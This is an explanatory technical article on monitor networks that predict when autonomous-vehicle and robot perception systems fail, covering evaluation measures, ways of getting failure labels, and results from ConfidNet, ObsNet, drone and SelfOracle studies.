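# Monitor networks that predict perception failures, and the risk that both networks fail together

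## What a monitor network is and how its work is measured

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) or other sensors into statements about the surroundings. One kind, the object detector, takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. If the detector misses a pedestrian crossing a foggy road, it returns an empty list, which is also the correct answer for an empty road, so the software that plans the vehicle's path receives no signal to brake. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure. Misses are common. On 2,693 images of people from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector YOLOv8 located 64.3% of the people. A lower confidence threshold would have found more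 of them but also produced more boxes where there was no one.

A monitor is a component that runs beside the perception network and estimates whether its current output is wrong. A monitor that is itself a neural network is a monitor network, and the network whose output the system acts on is the primary network. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) explains that a monitor may read the primary network's inputs, internal layers or outputs, and that it leaves the primary network unchanged. A developer can therefore add a monitor to a finished detector without retraining the detector. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a safer action, such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to a person. The monitor helps only if it catches the primary network's errors. The two networks are often trained on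 the same data, so the same input may cause both to fail.

Warning systems of this general kind are already on the road, and some have failed to warn the driver. Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that FSD did not detect glare and other common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*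 (2026), a letter to Tesla that still describes the defect as alleged, says the drivers may not have known that anything was wrong.

### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The monitor that takes the least extra work would be the confidence score that the primary network already produces. But neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the scores as they stand are unusable for detecting failures. Part of the reason is that training usually rewards a classifier for correct labels and does not explicitly require its confidence to fall when it is likely to be wrong.

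Missed objects pose a more basic problem, because a confidence score belongs to a box and a missed pedestrian may have no box. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested how well the scores indicate misses anyway. They ran a lidar detector on 6,019 frames of city driving, and in 918 of these it missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. Their baseline monitor used the highest confidence score in each frame and treated a low value as a warning. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. The baseline got 0.436, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. They suggest this is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and among many objects at least one will score high.

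Taking one maximum per frame is crude, and a better use of the scores might improve the result, although averaging over four frames did not (it gave 0.423). Older evidence also supports using confidence. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared a separate failure predictor with the vision systems' own confidence indicators. The built-in indicators often did better, and adding the two signals improved on both. Confidence is therefore worth including as one signal, but it is weakest when the error is a failure to produce any output.

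### Where the idea came from

Monitor networks draw on two lines of work. In robotics, Morris and colleagues introduced the idea of introspection, meaning a robot's assessment of its own state, and Grimmett, Triebel and their colleagues later applied it to perception. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) give this history in *Introspective Perception* and note that the perception work judged a classifier by how realistic its uncertainty estimates were. The other line began in computer vision, where Jammalamadaka and colleagues trained a separate classifier, an "evaluator", on examples of the successes and failures of a program that estimated people's poses in photographs.

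Zhang and colleagues generalized the second idea with a method called ALERT, intended for vision systems that fail "abruptly without warning". They ran the base system on images with known answers, recorded how wrong it was on each, and trained a second model to predict that error from the image alone. The second model was a support vector machine, a standard pre-deep-learning method, and for several tasks it used the same 14 generic image features, such as colour and texture. It could predict failures of programs that label every pixel of a scene, find vanishing points, or estimate how memorable a picture is. It did not need the base system's output at run time, so it could reject a bad image before the base system spent time processing it.

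They also proposed two ways to score such a predictor. The first plots the base system's accuracy against the share of images on which it gives an answer. The second gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts half a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. When they varied the penalty, the range in which the predictor helped differed widely across six applications. In one, it helped when the penalty for an error was between 0.14 and 9 times the reward for a correct answer; in another, it helped only between 0.41 and 0.67 times. Outside these ranges, it was better for the base system to answer every time or not at all.

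Zhang and colleagues raised an objection to their own method that also applies to later work built on it: data used to train a model that predicts the base system's errors could instead be used to train a better base system. They replied that many vision systems of the time were not learned at all. They also argued that when a task has many possible outputs, knowing that an answer is wrong does little to identify the right one, and that the predictor can use features, such as the overall look of a scene, that are hard to build into the base system.

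The first reply does not apply to perception networks, which are learned by definition. The second still holds for detectors, since an alarm that the detector missed somebody does not give that person's location. The third holds only to the extent that the monitor uses information that the primary network lacks or has not exploited. A result in the same paper hints that this condition matters. The base system for memorability used many of the same image features as ALERT, and ALERT still predicted its failures, but less well than in the other applications.

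Deep networks soon replaced the hand-made features; Daftry and colleagues, for instance, used one to predict when a drone's vision would fail. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes what was by then a recognisable method. Researchers train an auxiliary network on the base network's successes and failures, then run the two together. Other groups had already applied versions of this method to steering, obstacle avoidance and object detection. No standard name emerged, and "introspection", "self-assessment", "integrity monitoring" and "run-time monitoring" all refer to much the same thing.

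### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a large neighbouring field concerned with recognising inputs unlike those the training data represents. This is a different problem from predicting whether a particular network will get an input wrong. Researchers still often present out-of-distribution detectors as safety monitors, reasoning that a network should be reliable on what it was trained for and unreliable elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues said explicitly that they were predicting a network's errors, and that they were concerned with familiar but difficult images.

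Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the distinction precise by defining a model's scope as the set of all inputs x for which its output f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x). A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. A network with different weights will generally have a different scope and so need a different monitor. The distribution of the training data, by contrast, does not depend on which network is trained on it, and its edge is hard to locate.

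The examples come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the test pictures were brightened, making them unlike the training data, a ResNet-34 classifier's accuracy dropped by about 13% at the second level of brightening, but it still labelled more than 80% correctly. Flagging every picture at that level would mostly have rejected correct labels. The same classifier also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had been trained on, and a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag those errors.

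Guérin and colleagues tested how much this difference matters in practice by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each test image, and counting how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object absent from training, which is the most favourable case because the classifier cannot be right about them, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. It did worse on distorted images and on images deliberately altered to fool the classifier. The 7% figure also depends on the mix of familiar and novel images. Each test set contained a whole collection of novel images, all counted as errors. Where novel objects are rare, mistakes on familiar images make up more of the total, and the same perfect detector would miss a larger share.

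Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, though their goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. They object that common methods measure something else, such as uncertainty about which label to choose. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane with confidence if the airplane has features that the classifier uses to tell the two animals apart, while an ordinary picture of a cat can be ambiguous. Uncertainty therefore isn't a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, or the reverse. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar conditions still matter when planning tests, because a monitor may catch errors well in one kind of condition and badly in another.

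### The measures

In a hypothetical test, the primary network processes 1,000 images and fails on 100 of them. A failure could mean, for example, that the detector missed at least one pedestrian. The monitor catches 80 of these failures and also rejects 45 of the 900 correct outputs.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary network wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
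| Primary network right | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Detection coverage is the share of the primary network's failures that the monitor catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Residual hazard is the share of all images on which the primary network is wrong and the monitor stays silent: 20 of 1,000, or 0.02.
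- Availability cost is the share of all images on which the primary network is right and the monitor rejects its output: 45 of 1,000, or 0.045.

In selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, coverage instead means the share of inputs the system accepts. Here that would be 87.5%.

Detection coverage counts the failures that the monitor catches, as a share of all failures. Residual hazard counts the ones it misses, as a share of all images. This gives the basic relation:

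residual hazard = primary failure rate × (1 − detection coverage)

In the example, undetected failures make up 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of all outputs. Availability cost is the share of correct outputs times the false-alarm rate, 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Because correct outputs far outnumber failures, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that 45 of the 125 alarms per 1,000 outputs, more than a third, are false.

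The terms residual hazard and availability cost come from the same four researchers who defined model scope. Their paper *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) also reports an experiment that shows why no single measure is enough. The researchers fitted two simple monitors to a small CIFAR-10 classifier and tested them on a set of images that included some brightened ones. The percentages here are the paper's published figures divided by the classifier's rates of wrong and right answers. The monitor that used the classifier's own internal features caught about 23% of the errors and rejected about 23% of the correct answers, which is what rejecting images at random would achieve. The other monitor, which used features from a separately trained network, caught about 57% of the errors and rejected about 45% of the correct answers. That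 is somewhat better than chance but loses a large share of the correct answers. Both monitors were quick illustrations, and neither was trained on examples of failure.

An error count gives every error the same weight, even though reading a stop sign as a speed limit is worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. In their general form, the measures of Guerin and colleagues therefore weight each outcome by its consequences for safety and for the task. This can change a monitor's results drastically. In a driving simulator, they tested a rule-based monitor in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor caught about three quarters of the wrong outputs, at an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted accidents instead, it prevented only half, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because any alarm stopped it for the rest of the run.

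*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010), a study of ordinary programs with a checker attached, defines detection coverage as the probability that the checker flags a failure of the primary program, given that the failure has occurred. The 80% in the table is therefore the share of this primary network's 100 failures that the monitor flagged. The same monitor could have a different coverage with another detector or in another city.

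Suppose that engineers retrain the primary network and fix 50 of its 100 failures, all of them among the 80 that the monitor used to catch. If the monitor reads only the image, its alarms stay the same. It now catches 30 of the 50 remaining failures, so coverage drops from 80% to 60%. The 50 alarms on the fixed images are now false alarms, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. Residual hazard is still 0.02 because the monitor misses the same 20 failures as before.

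The opposite can also happen if retraining removes the failures that the monitor used to miss. Popov and Strigini argue more generally that the dependability of the two components, each measured separately, does not determine the dependability of the whole. Counting the 20 silent failures requires testing the two networks together, because the monitor may miss the primary network's errors more often than it would if the two networks failed independently. This is called correlated failure.

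## Training a monitor on the primary network's mistakes

Developers usually train a monitor network in five steps:

1. Freeze the primary network, so that its weights stop changing.
2. Run it on data with known answers.
3. Score each output against the known answer.
4. Turn the score into a failure label, the target that the monitor will learn to predict.
5. Train the monitor to predict that label from whatever it can observe at run time, when nobody knows the answer.

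*DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), gives a general form of this procedure. Let f be the frozen network, x an input, y its known answer, and ℓ(y, f(x)) the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. A second model e learns to predict this loss from x alone by minimising the average of (e(x) − ℓ(y, f(x)))² over the examples. Lahlou and colleagues want to know where more data would help, so they also subtract from e(x) an estimate of the error that no model could avoid. A safety monitor can skip this subtraction because an unavoidable error is as dangerous as any other.

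Developers freeze the primary network because a monitor fits only one version of it. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) expect that after a small update to the perception system, developers can fine-tune the existing monitor instead of training a new one. Some systems skip the freezing. *FSNet* (2021) jointly trains a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, and the network that detects its failures. The developers then have to check that joint training has not made the segmentation worse.

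### What counts as a failure

For a classifier, the obvious label is whether each prediction was right or wrong. This label fits the measures defined earlier, which count failures, but it doesn't record how serious a mistake was. A narrow mistake between two similar road signs gets the same label as a confident and absurd one.

The alternative is to keep the loss itself as the label. This suits tasks such as estimating distance, where the error is already a number and a right-or-wrong label needs a cut-off. In one experiment, Rabiee and Biswas set the cut-off at one metre, so an estimate 0.9 metres off was correct and one 1.1 metres off was a failure. However, the size of an error is only loosely related to its danger, so the labels in their monitor for a robot's distance estimates also include the error's direction. The robot may drive into an obstacle if the system overestimates its distance,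 while an underestimate makes the robot avoid something that isn't there.

An object detector's output is harder to label because it contains many boxes and can miss objects. A common overall score is average precision, which is computed by ranking the boxes by confidence and averaging precision (the share of boxes that are correct) over levels of recall (the share of objects found). A single frame usually contains too few objects for a stable value. *The many faces of reliability of visual perception for autonomous driving* (Bursuc, 2022) mentions earlier work by Rahman and colleagues that predicted a detector's mean average precision from statistics compiled over a sequence of frames.

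A label based on average precision over a window of frames describes the detector's overall performance and can hide a single dangerous error. Suppose the window contains 40 pedestrians, and the detector finds 39 of them with no false boxes. Its average precision is about 0.98, which any reasonable threshold would count as a success, even if the missed pedestrian is directly ahead of the car.

A label for critical misses, such as Yatbaz and colleagues' criterion of a missed road user in the corridor ahead, avoids this problem and reflects the hazard much more closely. But it ignores false boxes, which can cause needless braking, and it depends on how the engineers draw the corridor. The narrower definition also gives the monitor fewer failures to learn from, and failures are often scarce already.

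### Why the training set holds too few failures

Every developer already has the primary network's training set, which comes with known answers. It is a poor source of failures, because training reduces the network's errors on those same examples.

Suppose a classifier gets 99.5% of its 50,000 training images right, but only 92% of new images.

| Images with known answers | Number | Accuracy | Failures |
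|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 50,000 | 99.5% | 250 |
| New images | 50,000 | 92% | 4,000 |
| New images, small set | 5,000 | 92% | 400 |

The primary network fails on 250 images in the training set, compared with 4,000 in the same number of new images. A monitor that never raises an alarm would agree with 99.5% of the labels from the training set, but in use its detection coverage would be zero and its residual hazard would be 0.08. A monitor that correctly learned the average risk from the training set would estimate it at 0.5%, a sixteenth of the rate on new images.

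The training failures also differ in kind from the failures on new images. The network got those 250 images wrong even after repeatedly seeing their labels, so many of them are probably ambiguous or mislabelled. Its errors on new images include ordinary pictures that its learned rules don't cover. In the worst case, the monitor recognises only images like those 250. If such images appear at the same rate in new data, it catches 250 of 4,000 failures, or about 6%. A real monitor should generalise better, but the training labels don't ensure that it will.

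The ResNet-34 classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested got about 99.7% of its training pictures right, so the example is not extreme. Lahlou and colleagues warn that an error predictor fitted to training-set errors will generalise badly and tend to underestimate uncertainty.

### Held-out data

The direct remedy is to set aside some labelled data before training the primary network and take the failure labels from that data. This is the basic version of DEUP. In the example above, 5,000 held-out images would supply 400 failures, more than the whole training set supplies, and these would be the kind of errors the network makes on new images.

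Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy problem. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports a standard deviation with each prediction, to points at the two ends of an interval. In the empty middle, the standard deviation was far smaller than the actual error. An error predictor that learned from the model's observed errors gave more reasonable estimates there. They also explain an advantage over a popular method, which trains several networks and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. That method misses a systematic mistake shared by all the networks, whereas an error predictor can learn about the mistake if it occurs in the held-out data.

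The primary network can't learn from data held out to train the monitor. When data is scarce, Lahlou and colleagues use cross-validation instead. They split the data at random into several parts, train a temporary predictor on all parts but one, record its errors on the remaining part, and repeat for each part. This gives errors on unseen data without permanently holding any out, but the errors come from the temporary predictors, each trained on less data than the final one. They also give the monitor features that describe how densely the training data covers the neighbourhood of an input and how much the model's predictions vary there. In their tests, where the main predictor was repeatedly retrained on new data, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

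A held-out set will still miss many rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 images will probably not appear in a set of 5,000. The held-out set also cannot include failures from conditions that are missing from the whole collection. If nobody recorded at night, holding out a tenth of the recordings will not show how the primary network fails at night.

### Learning the probability of the true class

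The other way to deal with scarce errors is to learn more from every example, including those the primary network gets right. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) used this idea to develop ConfidNet for classifiers and segmentation networks.

A classifier outputs a probability for each of K classes and picks the highest. That highest value is its usual confidence score. ConfidNet instead learns the probability that the classifier gave to the true class y*:

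TCP(x, y*) = P(Y = y* | w, x)

Here x is the image and w stands for the classifier's weights. Suppose a classifier is shown a truck and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "car" and 0.3 to "truck". The usual confidence score, which is the highest class probability, is 0.6, the same as if the classifier had correctly assigned 0.6 to "truck". The true-class probability is 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

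If the classifier gives the true class a probability above 1/2, no other class can match it, so the classifier is right. If it gives the true class less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the classifier is wrong. Between these values it can be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities for right and wrong answers overlapped very little in practice.

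Nobody knows the true class at run time, so the monitor has to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to it. Corbière and colleagues freeze the classifier and attach a small five-layer network to its internal features. They train this network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability, averaged over the training images. They then copy the classifier's feature layers and fine-tune the copy for the monitor, leaving the original unchanged.

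*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) repeated the tests over five runs on MNIST and SVHN (pictures of digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). Its main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. Here, precision is the share of alarms that point to real errors and recall is the detection coverage, so AUPR is roughly the average precision of the alarms over all levels of coverage. Random alarms would score about the classifier's error rate, which differs between rows of the table, so values are comparable only within a row.

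| Data and classifier | Classifier's own confidence | ConfidNet, training-set labels | ConfidNet, held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

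With training-set labels, ConfidNet beat the classifier's own confidence in every test, by 2 to 12 percentage points. The gain was smallest on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it came entirely from fine-tuning the copied feature layers; before that, the monitor scored 71.3%, the same as the classifier's own confidence. On CamVid, a road-scene dataset and the test closest to driving, ConfidNet scored 50.5% in the 2019 experiments, compared with 48.5% for the classifier's own confidence.

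The held-out column is surprising given the warning from Lahlou and colleagues, because training the monitor on labels from a held-out tenth of the data made it worse in four of the five cases. In three of those, it was worse than the classifier's own confidence. Corbière and colleagues explain this by the number of errors. On MNIST, the classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the small held-out set contained no more errors than the large training set. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.6% on the training data and 66.0% on the held-out data. With 50,000 images in total, that is roughly 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors, and the two versions of the monitor performed equally well.

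The two papers also evaluate different abilities of the monitor. AUPR depends only on how the monitor ranks the images, so a monitor that estimates every risk at one-sixteenth of its true value can still get a perfect AUPR if the order is right. The ConfidNet results therefore show that a monitor can learn a useful ranking from a training set, but not whether it can learn the actual level of risk.

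In the 2019 experiments, the richer label accounts for a little under half of ConfidNet's improvement over the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, and most of it on CamVid. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's own confidence had an AUPR of 45.4%, compared with 48.0% for a ConfidNet trained on plain right-or-wrong labels and 49.9% for one trained on the true-class probability. The corresponding figures on CamVid were 48.5%, 49.0% and 50.5%. The gains from the richer label are therefore small, at 1.9 and 1.5 points, and seem to come from single runs.

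ConfidNet's training gives it no examples of kinds of failure that the training images do not cause. If the classifier gives the true class a probability close to 1 on nearly every training image, that probability is almost constant and carries little information as a training label. An object outside the classifier's list of classes has no true-class probability, so it cannot be labelled this way. Corbière and colleagues name the small number of available errors as a limitation and suggest creating errors artificially.

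This limitation became more serious as classifiers got better at fitting their training sets. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that methods like ConfidNet may fail when training accuracy is high, because the classifier then makes few or no errors on the training set. Several of the newer methods they list drop the separate monitor and instead train the classifier so that its own confidence ranks its answers better. One of them, CRL, uses a record of how often the classifier got each image right during training, which includes failures even when the finished classifier makes none on those images. Another, OpenMix, adds training images that belong to none of the classes.

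Zhu and colleagues train the classifier to reach a "flat minimum", a setting of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They reason that a correct answer that survives such changes has a wide margin of confidence, which separates it from the wrong answers. They report that their method predicted failures better than the others they compared, including on test images that differed from the training data. These methods have partly replaced ConfidNet for classifiers, but they require access to the primary network's training, so an engineer cannot add them to a finished network. A better confidence score is also of little use for objects that a detector misses altogether.

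### Manufactured failures

If the primary network makes too few errors, developers can provoke some. ObsNet, introduced by Besnier and colleagues in 2021 and described by Bursuc, does this for segmentation networks with adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed from the network itself, that makes the network's output wrong. ObsNet's developers alter only the pixels inside one randomly shaped region of a training image, to lower the network's score for its current prediction there. The region stands in for an unknown object on the road, and the monitor learns to mark where the primary network fails under attack. At run time, the monitor examines ordinary images that have not been attacked.

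The supply of such failures is unlimited, and the shape of the attacked region affects the monitor's performance. Bursuc compares false-positive rates at a true-positive rate of 95%, where lower is better. The rate was 51.9% when the attack covered the whole image, 46.8% when it covered the pixels of one class, 45.5% for a square and 44.6% for a random shape. Local attacks were clearly more useful than global ones, but the three local kinds differed little. The comparison does not include a monitor trained without attacks, so it does not measure how much the manufactured failures help. Bursuc also notes that ObsNet cannot locate the unfamiliar object precisely and that its error score does not indicate the type of uncertainty.

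An attack finds inputs on which the network is weak, but an image with a region of computed noise may not resemble the images on which the network fails in traffic, such as those showing fog or a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Tests on natural failures are needed to show whether a monitor trained on attacks can predict those failures too.

A more realistic approach is to degrade the images in ways that weather and cameras do. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, tried this with a classifier for German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clear images. They took its 4,110 test images and added haze and blur. For haze, they mixed each pixel with a fixed haze colour:

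new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

The number ε sets the intensity. Five levels of haze combined with five of blur gave 25 versions of the test set, or 102,750 images.

They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and labelled the whole version based on that accuracy. At 70% or more the vehicle may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen versions fell into the top band, seven into the middle and three into the lowest. A convolutional network trained on these labels put 92% of the test images into the right band, compared with the 60% it would have scored by always answering "normal".

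The 92% measures how well the monitor predicts the labels, not what share of the classifier's errors it detects. Each label describes a condition, and every image in that condition gets the same label, whether or not the classifier read the sign correctly. In a condition where the classifier is right 75% of the time, a monitor that predicted every label correctly would report normal operation for all images, including the quarter that the classifier got wrong. The score is probably also too high, because Vardal and colleagues pooled the degraded images before splitting them at random into training and test sets. Each photograph existed in 25 versions, so almost every test image had near-copies in the training set, and the levels of haze and blur were the same in both sets.

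Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and acknowledge that a real application would need more factors and less uniform effects. More fundamentally, engineers can simulate only the conditions they think of. A monitor trained only on haze and blur, for example, has had no examples of low sun or a sticker on the sign.

### Labels from a second sensor or from later frames

All the remedies so far need known answers, which people usually supply by labelling the data. Rabiee and Biswas instead have the robot use two sources to label failures itself as it drives around, so the failures are natural ones from the place where it works.

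One source of training labels is a better sensor. If a robot estimates distance with a pair of ordinary cameras and also carries a depth camera, the difference between the two estimates is treated as the error. Daftry and colleagues had earlier used stereo vision to label data for their drone. The extra sensor is needed only while collecting data, so an operator could put an expensive lidar on a few robots and use the labels to train a monitor for the whole fleet. A slow but accurate program that processes the recordings afterwards can replace the extra sensor.

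Rabiee and Biswas drove a robot for more than 1.4 kilometres, indoors and outdoors, and recorded about 120,000 frames. The monitor learned, for instance, that reflections in puddles make the system see obstacles that do not exist. When the researchers grouped the monitor's predicted errors, two causes stood out: reflections and glare, and dark stripes at the foot of walls. Nobody had to list these causes in advance, which is an advantage over using simulated haze and blur.

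The other source of labels is consistency over time. Rabiee and Biswas applied it to a program that works out a robot's position by tracking small visual features from frame to frame while it builds a map. After more frames, the program has a better estimate of where a feature is in space. It can project that point back into the image and measure how far off its original match was. Rabiee and Biswas checked the robot's estimated movement against a lidar system to make sure it was accurate enough for this, so even these labels relied partly on a second sensor.

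The monitor then predicted the reliability of each part of the image, and the positioning program gave less weight to unreliable features. On more than seven kilometres of campus recordings, split into training and test drives, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the error in estimated movement fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. On KITTI, an easier public collection of road recordings, the average error was 0.77% both with and without the monitor. In two of the simulated drives, the monitor worsened the results because the program rejected unreliable features during fast turns and had too few left to keep track.

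Unlike the positioning program, GA-Net is a deep neural network. It estimates distance from two camera images, and Rabiee and Biswas used it to test the method in a driving simulator. They compared the monitor with an ensemble, in which three copies of GA-Net each make an estimate and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. They trained GA-Net and the monitor on the same city data, then tested the monitor and the ensemble on new drives in that city and in an unfamiliar neighbourhood.

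| | Monitor | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, same city | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| F1 score, same city | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Recall, new neighbourhood | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| F1 score, new neighbourhood | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Time per image | 17 ms | 245 ms |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. A method that flagged almost nothing still scored 0.50 for recall, so the recall figures appear to be averages over failures and correct outputs rather than the share of failures detected. On these measures the ensemble was slightly better overall, and its lead in F1 grew in the new neighbourhood. The monitor's predicted probabilities fitted the observed errors better in both places, and it ran almost fifteen times as fast as the ensemble.

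This kind of labelling also helps make up for the shortage of serious failures to train on. A robot rarely loses track of its position completely, but it often makes small errors on things like its own moving shadow. A monitor trained on those errors learns to flag shadows as unreliable, which helps prevent a complete failure when a shadow fills most of the picture.

Some failures still get no label. If the second sensor is wrong in the same way as the first, the two agree and the robot labels the output as correct. Labels from later frames miss errors that persist. If a detector never finds a certain parked trailer, for example, its outputs are consistent from frame to frame. The robot can also collect failures only in places it has visited and where the second sensor works.

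Rabiee and Biswas consider whether a learned monitor will make the same mistakes as a learned primary network that receives the same images. They answer that the monitor has the easier task, because recognising that an image is too dark is easier than estimating distances in it. This is plausible for errors caused by too little information in the image. But having an easier task does not help the monitor when a clear image shows something missing from both networks' training data.

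## What the monitor observes

A monitor can read the primary network's input, internal layers or output. This choice affects which signs of failure the monitor can use, how much access developers need to the primary network, and how much the monitor depends on that network's processing.

### The camera image alone

Daftry and colleagues built an early deep monitor network for a small drone that flew through forest with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's perception program estimated depth by comparing successive images and built a local 3D map from those estimates. A planner then checked 78 possible five-metre paths against the map and picked one. An error in the depth estimates could make a path that led into a tree look clear.

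The monitor used only the camera images, in two forms. One stream of convolutional layers processed the current frame, and the other processed several frames of optical flow, which records how far each point in the picture has moved since the previous frame. Fast rotation was a common cause of bad depth estimates, and it is clearer in optical flow than in a single frame. A further layer merged the two streams into one list of features, which a support vector machine used to compute a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable images.

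To make the labels, Daftry and colleagues flew the drone with a pair of stereo cameras and treated the stereo depth as correct. They scored each image by the share of candidate paths that the single-camera program had rightly classified as free or blocked. The label therefore measures how much a depth error matters to the planner, not its size in metres. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept continuous sequences together when dividing the data, so the validation set was not full of near-copies of training images.

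The depth program also estimated its own uncertainty as a variance for each pixel, and Daftry and colleagues compared the monitor with the average of these variances. They discarded the images that each method rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. The remaining error was lower when they used the monitor. They report similar results after replacing the depth program with a neural network and with a regression method. The regression method was less accurate, and its own uncertainty estimate was barely better than chance at identifying its bad depth estimates.

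In the flight tests, a score above 0.5 made the drone abandon its planned path and move sideways, up or down without turning, for about three seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in. Daftry and colleagues report that the drone did significantly worse without the monitor, especially in dense forest, but they give the distances it flew without the monitor only in a chart.

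The flight result measures the combined effect of the monitor and the escape moves. Daftry and colleagues designed the moves by hand to counter two known causes of failure, rotation and bad exposure. A drone that made the same moves at random times might also have flown further, but they do not report testing this. The alarms look sensible, since they came on overexposed images, during fast turns, and over open ground missing from the training data. But the drone had no stereo reference during these flights, so nobody could check how many alarms were correct.

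Like ALERT, a monitor that reads only the image can run before the primary network. But when an update changes the primary network's errors, the alarms stay the same until somebody retrains the monitor.

### Unfamiliar images

Some input monitors need no examples of failure. The coarsest check whether a vehicle is inside its operational design domain, the conditions, such as weather, place and time of day, for which its developers designed it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of monitoring and notes that it may miss a network's failures inside those conditions.

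A finer check compares each image with the training images. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe, does this with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. After training on normal driving, it rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′ over all N pixel values:

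e = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the error that normal driving should exceed with probability ε:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F is the cumulative distribution. In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a mean error of about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. SelfOracle also averages the error over several frames so one odd frame does not cause an alarm.

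Stocco and Calzana tested this in a driving simulator with three networks that steer a car directly from camera images. These networks combine perception and control, so a failure meant that the car crashed or left the road. All training was in good conditions, and the tests then added darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a detection if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

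| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

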